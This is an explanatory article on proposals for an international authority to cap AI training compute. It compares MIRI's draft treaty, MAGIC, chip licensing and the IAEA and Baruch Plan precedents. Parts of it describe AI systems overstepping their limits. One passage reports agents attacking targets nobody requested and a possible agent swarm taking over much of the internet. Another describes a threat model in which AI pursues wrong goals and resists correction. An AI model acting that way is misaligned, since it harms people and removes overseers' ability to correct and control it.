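# A global authority to cap AI development: whether it could work and whether it would be dangerous

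## What a cap on AI development is, and why it would have to be global

A cap on AI development is a legal limit on how far anyone may advance artificial intelligence. The most detailed proposals limit the computation used to train a model, because governments can count computer chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. Supporters want the cap to apply in every country and to be upheld by an international authority, a body that states set up to make or apply binding rules on AI. Such an authority would have much less power than a world government, which would have supreme coercive power over all states in all matters.

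No global authority to cap AI development exists as of December 2026. In September, 22 political leaders, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Australia, asked UN members to explore a new institution for advanced AI. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that their statement is not binding and does not create an agency, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

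The demand for a cap reached a wide public on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public firmly supports going ahead. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a Democratic former national security adviser, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. More than 70,000 people have signed it. The statement does not specify a technical limit, an enforcing body or a penalty. A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence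 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft treaty that specifies all three in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

### Training, FLOP and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. Each time the network makes a prediction, the algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments of text, images or sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stage, pre-training, as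 taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with chosen examples and rewards, a stage called post-training. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The unit for all this arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of such steps that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as

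training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of text fragments).

The six comes from roughly two operations per weight when the network makes its prediction and four when the algorithm computes the correction. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

FLOP/s, by contrast, is a speed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022 to 2025, reaches at most about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common for training, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that practical rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 50,000 chips about two months, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 chips about a month. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the safety report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft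 treaty cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. The treaty would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP.

Inference means running a trained model. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A cap on training therefore leaves existing models in use, which is a large part of its appeal. The cap has to come before anyone trains a model that can do catastrophic harm, because a ban on further training would not remove that model. Scher and colleagues concede that if such a model already exists, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. The distinction between training and use has also become less clear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly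 from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger training runs.

### What counts as superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system that beats every mathematician is not superintelligent if people still do other mental work better. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain, but it would have to do so in all of them to be superintelligent. Superintelligence also differs from artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at about human level in all domains. Researchers at MIRI want to stop before that level too, because human-level systems could take over AI research and shorten the time to superintelligence.

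Recent US official usage has made the word "superintelligence" ambiguous. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released alongside the order, sets out voluntary safety checks for the models that companies are building now and does not involve a cap.

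Nobody can test a model for superintelligence before the model exists, so a law needs a proxy that inspectors can check in advance, and training compute serves as a rough one. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they set their limit low.

### Caps, pauses, slowdowns and licences

In public debate, people often confuse four kinds of limit on AI development. One is a cap, which forbids work above a set threshold but allows work below it. The usual form is a compute cap, a law that bans training any model with more than a set amount of compute.

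A pause stops AI development temporarily. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

Amodei now wants a slowdown, which would limit the pace of progress without setting a ceiling. Training would continue, and the aim is to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

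Licensing means an authority gives permission case by case. The United States came close to this in June 2026, when the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of its model GPT-5.6 and officials approved early access customer by customer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* called this a de facto licensing regime. The arrangement covered only release; OpenAI had already trained the model.

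Actual proposals mix these approaches. The 2025 Statement calls for a prohibition with conditions for ending it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. MIRI's draft combines a cap with licensing for medium-sized training runs and is meant to last for decades if necessary.

These differences affect how much enforcement each measure needs. A slowdown by the leading country can do some good even if a rival ignores it, as long as the rival is far enough behind. A cap meant to last until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe has to bind every developer until they do.

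### The argument for global reach

Supporters' reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction.
2. One developer, anywhere, is enough to bring it about.
3. Each developer, and each state, gains by continuing while others hold back.
4. So only a limit that binds every developer removes the danger.

Supporters mainly fear losing control of AI. A model gets whatever goals it has from training, not directly from its developers, and researchers can only partly interpret the weights that training produces. A system far more capable than people might therefore pursue the wrong goals and prevent anyone from correcting it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes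 to outperform humans at every task. These estimates are opinions, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. By September 2026, Amodei had pointed to a swarm of OpenAI agents that carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had warned that a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

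Unlike most regulation, a cap on AI is meant to prevent a harm that a single developer anywhere could cause to everyone. If one country runs unsafe factories, its neighbours are mostly still safe, but a superintelligence that escaped control would not stay in the country that built it. Careful developers would therefore gain no protection from their own care. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that even if one scientist solved the problem of control, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution.

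A serious reply is that well-built AI could protect against AI that others build carelessly. Amodei expects it to be among the best defences, and if he is right, a reckless developer who arrives late will face a world that is already prepared. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may stay cheaper than any defence, and that even where defence eventually wins, there may be a dangerous period first. Much of the case for a global cap depends on this dispute. If well-built AI can contain carelessly built AI, the world needs careful developers to stay ahead, and a cap that holds them back could do harm.

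Developers also have an incentive to continue, because one who stops alone loses customers and influence without reducing the danger. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would go on without him. The same reasoning appears among governments. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted.

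This premise can describe two situations. If each side would rather win the race than see both sides stop, each has a reason to cheat on any agreement, and only outside enforcement can hold it together. If each side instead believes the winner would perish along with everyone else, each would prefer to stop, provided it could be sure the others had stopped too, so what they mainly lack is assurance. MIRI's hopes depend on governments moving from the first situation to the second as they come to take the risk seriously, and MIRI says the political will is not there yet.

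### How much time a partial halt would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next most advanced developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Later measurements support the six-month figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from that finding. In May 2026, a US government testing centre put the strongest Chinese model it had examined about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

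But six months is how long a Chinese developer would need to reach the point where the Americans stopped, and progress after that might be slower. Following saves Chinese laboratories a great deal of effort, because they can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and buy training data after the price has dropped. Without a leader to follow, ChinaTalk estimates, they would be 13 or 14 months behind. The newsletter concludes that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, perhaps without any agreement with China. That is a good argument for a slowdown by one country, but a much weaker one for a halt, because the other country would eventually catch up.

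The figure of a couple of years is less well supported. It rests on a 2025 comparison of the best models from each country, and a third country's speed would depend on the chips it could get. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. This is why every serious design begins with the United States and China. But a cap must cover other countries too, because nearly a fifth of the world's capacity is a lot when the leaders have stopped advancing. No one knows how far today's best models are from superintelligence, so neither estimate can be used to predict when the danger itself would arrive.

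A cap can apply worldwide even if some countries don't sign it. MIRI's authors expect a coalition led by the United States and China to draw in most countries and to obstruct AI development in the rest.

### Too weak or too strong

Critics raise two main objections. The first is that nobody could enforce the cap, because states would cheat, chips would go missing, and algorithmic progress (better methods that reach the same capability with less compute) would make any fixed limit obsolete. The second is that a body able to enforce the cap would be dangerous. An authority that can inspect every large data centre and call for force against violators might come under the control of people who would abuse those powers. The worst case is authoritarian lock-in, in which an unaccountable regime holds power and nobody can remove or outcompete it. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan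 are open to authoritarian abuse, including the central control of AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, but think that an uncontrolled race carries the greater risk of tyranny.

The first objection is that the authority would be too weak to do its job, and the second is that it would be too strong to be safe. No authority can be both with respect to the same power, but a critic can consistently argue that an authority states would agree to would fail, while one powerful enough to succeed would threaten everyone's freedom. This amounts to claiming that no level of power is both sufficient and safe. Supporters have to show that such a level exists, and their best argument is that finding and inspecting large clusters of chips is a far smaller task than governing people. An authority might also be too weak to stop a great power's secret project yet strong enough to bully small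 states or individual scientists.

Amodei describes stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he isn't making this double argument, because his reasons for calling it undesirable don't include a tyrannical enforcer. He cites the benefits of AI, his belief that developers can build it safely, and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

Algorithmic progress links the two objections. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, inspectors who begin with large data centres would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor consumer computers and think nobody should. Their draft restricts research into better algorithms to stop this decline, which gives the authority a say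 over what scientists may study as well as what companies may build.

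## The powers an international authority could hold

Whether a global authority would be too weak or too dangerous depends on which powers states give it. Supporters and critics both talk about its "enforcement powers", but the phrase covers five different things:

1. Information: governments or companies must report to the authority, for example on where their large computing clusters are.
2. Inspection: the authority's own staff may enter sites and check those reports.
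3. Rule-making: the authority can set binding limits, or grant and refuse licences, without asking every state to approve each decision.
4. Monopoly: only the authority may carry out the dangerous activity.
5. Coercion by its own means: the authority can stop a violator, or impose serious costs on one, without relying on a member state to do it.

Verification consists of gathering information and carrying out inspections. Enforcement in the strict sense starts after someone has broken a rule, and an authority that cannot coerce anyone itself has to leave it to others. An authority may also be able to order a punishment without being able to carry it out. For example, a council whose votes oblige states to impose sanctions has rule-making power, but it can do nothing more if the states ignore the vote.

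A body can hold the later of these powers without the earlier ones, so the common description of them as a ladder is only roughly right. For example, a state with a strong navy can blockade a country it has never inspected.

### What the IAEA may and may not do

Designers of AI treaties often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The agency belongs to the UN system and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The 1956 Statute of the IAEA gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need for this work, but only for projects that the agency supports and activities that states have asked it to check.

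In practice the terms come from an agreement with each country. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities but limits how inspectors may check it. A country can reject any individual inspector. On routine visits, inspectors see only the records and certain agreed "strategic points", and they need the government's agreement to look anywhere else. They usually give between a day and a week's notice, and may not operate equipment or give orders to staff. Inspections of a reactor can take up at most a sixth of one inspector's working year. The agency's Board of Governors can demand urgent access but cannot force entry. A country can also withdraw material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine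 fuel.

When inspectors find a violation, the case goes to the Board, a group of member states that decides by majority vote, with no vetoes. The Board calls on the country to correct the violation and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. If the country still refuses, the Board can cut off the agency's aid and ask for materials and equipment back, and the full membership can suspend the country's rights. These penalties matter only to a country that wants the agency's help. Binding sanctions or military force would have to come from the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

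Under the 1972 template for safeguards agreements, the IAEA's Board can refer a country to the Security Council without proving that it is building a bomb. The Board only has to find that inspectors cannot rule out a diversion to weapons, so a country can't clear itself by withholding evidence from them. An AI treaty could copy this rule, making an unexplained gap in a country's chip records enough for a referral.

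Even these inspection powers took decades to develop. Inspectors used to concentrate on what governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under a full safeguards agreement. The IAEA could make some changes under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. In May 1997 its Board approved a model for an additional protocol, which countries accept separately.

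The IAEA therefore has information and inspection powers, within limits that states have accepted. It has very little rule-making power. It can set safety conditions for projects it assists, but the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency has no monopoly, and its only means of coercion is to withdraw its own help.

### The Baruch Plan

Ten years before the IAEA's Statute, the United States proposed a much stronger body. In March 1946 a government committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended an Atomic Development Authority. It would have owned and controlled all the world's uranium and thorium mining, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the scheme relied less on inspection than on ownership of everything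 needed to make a bomb. The committee left out punishment to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union.

Bernard Baruch, the chief American negotiator, adopted most of this design and presented it to the UN on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity. Nations and their citizens would need its licence for less dangerous work, such as running research reactors. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognise misuse.

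Baruch also argued that a monopoly makes inspection easier. If only the authority may run certain plants, anyone else running one is committing a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what each government's plant is for. But a host country might seize one of the authority's plants, and Baruch estimated that it could then build a bomb within 12 months. He wanted plants and stockpiles spread around the world.

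Baruch's main addition was punishment. He listed offences that ranged from possessing a bomb to interfering with the authority's work, called for swift and certain penalties, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. But he gave the authority no army or police force, so states would presumably still have had to carry out the punishment.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. Baruch had offered to stop making American bombs and dispose of existing ones only after a system of control was working, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk.

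On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes. The Soviet Union could therefore block the plan using the veto power that Baruch wanted to restrict.

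It is unclear whether softer terms would have saved the plan. Some American allies thought Baruch was too rigid, and Time's *Atomic Age* reported displeasure in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. Soviet cables published by the Wilson Center show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where his veto would have protected him.

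Most of the evidence, however, suggests that giving way on the veto probably would not have produced an authority, though it might have kept the talks going for longer. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either.

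*International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period from 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. In 1946, for example, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. But the Soviet Union, which was racing to build the bomb, abstained, and without its support the ten votes made no difference.

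### Four designs for AI

AI proposals since 2023 combine the same powers in new ways. The most direct is the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), by ControlAI's founder. It would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and require governments to regulate those above 10^21. Unlike nuclear safeguards, its rules would apply equally to military projects. They would also cover possession and use, which would be far more disruptive than a cap on new training. As written, they would outlaw running GPT-4, which took at least ten times the permitted compute to train.

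States would carry out nearly all of this treaty themselves, by reporting where large numbers of advanced chips are, enforcing the ban at home and referring suspected violations to the Security Council. The treaty would not create an agency at first, but it would commit states to negotiating one. That agency would verify compliance, study how to control powerful AI and adjust the thresholds. It could also lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that superintelligence was safe to build. The draft is unclear about who would have the final say on the main threshold, because another article has states review it themselves at a yearly conference in Geneva. The draft names no penalties for a state that breaks the treaty.

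*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would also give a single international laboratory a worldwide legal monopoly on training models above the cap, which it too sets at 10^24 FLOP. The laboratory might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and look for designs they could prove safe. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work on systems cut off from the internet, under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for leaking secrets. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes the same laboratory and argues that the global cap would let it study dangerous systems without being drawn into a race.

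MAGIC would give inspectors the same advantage as Baruch's authority, because any very large training run outside its laboratory would be illegal. Unlike Baruch's authority, which would have controlled uranium from the mine onwards, MAGIC would not own the world's chips. Its member states would order cloud-computing companies, which rent out computing power, to refuse oversized training runs, and would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out or cheated. Hausenloy and colleagues think enforcing the limit at home would need no new monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. That may be true of customers who rent, but a government that trains models in its own data centre has no outside company to refuse it.

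The laboratory would also concentrate advanced AI development in one place, whereas Baruch wanted to spread atomic facilities out. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, though it would be less secure. Either way, whoever controlled MAGIC would control the most advanced AI in the world. They do not address whether governments would agree to any of this, but they suggest that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could grow into a treaty.

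*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a third option, a conditional AI safety treaty that includes neither a monopoly nor an exception for an international laboratory. Developers could train models above a compute threshold unless examiners from AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable, in which case governments would have to make them pause. These institutes are government testing centres that Britain, the United States, Japan and others have set up. They would set the threshold and test models during training, with access to the models' inner workings. Together they would have a kind of licensing power, but they could not enforce their decisions themselves.

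This arrangement depends heavily on trust because, for security reasons, an institute may be able to examine closely only models developed in its own country. The other institutes would have to accept its results. American officials would then judge American models and Chinese officials would judge Chinese ones, which is a weak check if each government suspects the other of racing ahead. Scholefield and colleagues say that international inspectors could help reduce this suspicion, but they treat inspectors as optional. The examiners' tools are also limited. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a decision to let training continue would rest on judgement.

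*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would build part of the limit into the chips themselves. One of its mechanisms, offline licensing, would allow each chip a limited number of calculations, after which the chip would shut down or slow severely until its owner obtained a new licence. The licence could arrive on a physical device, so the method would work even in a data centre with no internet connection. The proposal also includes a global register of chips, identity checks on large customers, export controls and limits on chip production.

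Expiring licences would give an international body that issued them coercive power of its own, without an army. The IAEA has to persuade states to act against a violator, but a licensing body could stop the chips just by withholding a renewal. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open whether a national regulator or a treaty body would issue the licences. The choice matters because a national regulator could keep renewing licences for its own country's laboratories, which would make the cap easy to evade, while a treaty body could shut down a great power's data centres.

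For now this is mostly a plan. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that a version running on the chips' built-in software might be ready within a year. A well-resourced attacker could tamper with that version, and hardware that resists tampering would need several years of research.

The table shows what the central body would hold under each design, as opposed to what its member states would do.

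| Body | Information | Inspection | Rule-making | Monopoly | Own means of coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes | Mostly at agreed sites | Only for projects it assists | No | Can withdraw its own aid |
| Baruch's authority | Yes | Yes | Licences for less dangerous work | Yes | None specified |
| Miotti's agency | Reports from states | Still to be negotiated | Perhaps, over thresholds | No | No |
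| MAGIC | Through its members | Members check each other | Could lower the cap | Yes | No |
| Conditional treaty | Reports from cloud companies | National institutes, perhaps international inspectors | Institutes set the threshold and judge models | No | No |
| Pause Button | Chip register | Yes | Licences | No | Yes, if a treaty body issues the licences |

### Three hard cases

Some arrangements are hard to classify. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a compute cap and set up a joint council to run it. If the council could issue binding decisions, it would be an international authority, even with only two members. But if every decision needed both votes, it could never act against either member, and if one cheated, the other would have to respond alone. The council could still be very powerful over other countries, because its members could jointly deny them chips or threaten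 them with force.

A single dominant state could also impose a global cap, perhaps by controlling the supply of chips, watching data centres by satellite and threatening anyone who exceeded the limit. It would have some of the five powers, above all coercion, but it would not be an international authority, because other states would not have set it up or agreed to its rules. So a global cap does not strictly require a global authority. The line between an international authority and one state's dominance can be disputed, because a list of an authority's powers does not show who would control them. In 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly. He had some reason for suspicion, since most UN members at the time were closer to Washington than to Moscow.

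The remaining case is a permanent inspectorate with no army, like the IAEA. Chatham House, a London research institute, observes that most international institutions lack the means to constrain the states and companies that lead in AI. An inspectorate would have the same problem, but states could design it so that its findings had consequences. They could widen its access. The body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, for example, can carry out "challenge inspections" when one member suspects another of cheating. States could also agree on the penalty in advance. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an International AI Organisation that would certify whether countries meet its standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The organisation would have no force of its own, but a country found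 not to meet the standards would lose access to markets without a new vote on sanctions. Members would still have to keep their promise to restrict trade, which would be hardest when the violator was a major trading partner.

### How far this is from world government

None of the bodies described here is close to being a world government. Each deals with a single technology, and most would depend on their members for any use of force. The IAEA's Statute also requires the agency to respect states' sovereign rights and lets members withdraw under certain conditions.

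The Baruch Plan went furthest, with a worldwide monopoly and punishment that no great power could block. Even so, Baruch said he wanted to limit the veto only in the field of atomic energy. He hoped that if control of atomic weapons worked, states might go on to control other weapons of mass destruction. A critic who fears that a limited authority would expand can point to that hope, but the argument also needs evidence about how such bodies grow, because an authority's powers on paper do not show whether it would expand.

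Much of the public argument goes wrong because the two sides have different bodies in mind. Supporters who compare the authority to the IAEA are describing a body that gathers information and carries out inspections, while critics who warn of a world government are describing one with unlimited power to coerce. The IAEA comparison makes the authority sound safe, but an authority with only those powers would, like the IAEA, depend on the Security Council for enforcement, and the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. Binding those two countries to the cap would require either their continuing consent or a stronger body than the IAEA. Critics need to say which proposal would give an authority the coercive power they fear. Of the four AI designs, only the Pause Button might, and only if states handed the licences to an international body.

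## Two detailed designs for a US–Chinese limit

The two fullest plans for limiting AI both depend on the continuing consent of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement that would stop AI from advancing until people know how to build superintelligence safely, even if that takes decades. Plan A, the main proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), would let AI keep advancing under a limit that the two governments raise together, and would delay superintelligence until 2040.

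### Who would run the MIRI agreement

The MIRI draft has fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses. Countries that join would form a coalition with an Executive Council and a technical body. The Council would begin with just the United States and China, though it could admit other powerful states later. The Council would set policy and appoint the head of the technical body, whose staff would track chips, review training plans and update the technical rules.

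Both Council members would have to agree to any new decision, and each could veto what the technical body does. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could report suspected violations, ask for inspections and suggest amendments, but they would have no vote. An amendment would take effect as soon as both Council members agreed on it.

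An earlier version gave the two powers much less control. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have had seats, and all member countries would have elected the other ten. Most decisions needed only a majority and no country had a veto, so the council could have ordered an inspection in China or the United States against that country's wishes.

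Scher and colleagues explain the change by saying that power over the agreement should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities". The United States and China are also more likely to sign an agreement they control. But that control also means the new Council can't act against either of them.

### What developers could still train

Article IV divides new training into three bands. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would first have to show the technical body its code and data and estimate the compute it would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing, so a French company training a medium-sized model in France would need permission from both Washington and Beijing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could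 pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, subject to the Council's vetoes.

This ban would have covered many of the models of 2025. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the line by mid-2025. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, which is four to five times the limit. The largest runs of that year used around 10^26 FLOP, about a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress, though how long the buffer would last is uncertain.

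The agreement would leave those models in use, since nobody could recall every copy of weights that developers have already published. But a developer could get around the ban by improving an old model instead of training a new one. The draft therefore sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of any model that existed before the agreement. That is about a fortieth of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-R1.

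Scher and colleagues based these numbers on the models and methods of August 2025. Governments that signed years later would start from stronger models, so they could not simply reuse the numbers.

### Chips, and the countries left outside

The training limit needs a second limit, on unmonitored chips. The draft would require any group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (16 "H100-equivalents"), which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility.

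The number 16 comes from how long a cheat would need. Scher and colleagues assume a low-precision number format, in which an H100 can reach about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and assume that it achieves half of that in practice. Sixteen chips then manage

16 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about a week and 10^24 FLOP takes about two years. So the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could train a medium-sized model without permission but would struggle to train a forbidden one. Someone with several such clusters could go faster by linking them, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on one job, or share connections faster than an ordinary internet line.

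Countries would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. Owners would keep their chips, but those with smaller clusters might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely. A large data centre could stay where it is and accept monitoring. If the monitors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would not be exempt, but they could negotiate less intrusive monitoring, with fewer visits by foreign inspectors.

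The technical body would also track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to countries outside the coalition. Both Council members would have to approve each sale of chip-making machines, even between coalition members, because a country might join, build factories with imported machines and then leave. The two Council members could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile enough to race ahead after leaving.

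These rules give countries a strong reason to join, because only members could own large AI clusters. Non-members could still rent computing power from monitored data centres abroad, although Scher and colleagues say the coalition could cut that off too.

Taiwan is an awkward case because its factories make most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues would copy an arrangement used for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

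### Restricted research

Article VIII would restrict work on more efficient or more powerful ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread over many small sites, and on better AI chips, to keep such advances from weakening the limits on training and chips. The technical body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Members could not fund, teach or publish anything in the prohibited class, and each would have to punish violations at home. Embedded auditors and interviews with researchers would help the two powers check each other's compliance.

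Research on specific uses of AI, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a better way to train a model on molecules may also improve training on text. Officials would have to decide such cases one at a time.

Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but consider it unavoidable. They point out that US law has restricted nuclear weapons research in a similar way since 1946. Information about weapon design is secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out without access to government files, and the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

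### Disputes, and the use of force

Under Article XI, a country that suspects another of cheating notifies it and the Council. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, the Council can collect evidence or order a challenge inspection, and the host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. When the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures up to and including military force.

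This procedure would be strong against most countries, but it could fail at the first vote if the accused were the United States or China. A challenge inspection and a finding that someone broke the rules both need the consent of the whole Council, and the draft doesn't bar an accused member from voting. Each of the two powers would still receive everything the technical body learns and would run its own intelligence operations, so it might well know that the other was cheating even if the Council could never make that finding.

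Members can use force without going through the Council. Under Article XII, any member may take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These must be "necessary and proportionate", and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it may sabotage computers, seize chips or take "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware".

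The article also sets limits on this power. A country that attacks must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government, and it must end the operation once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

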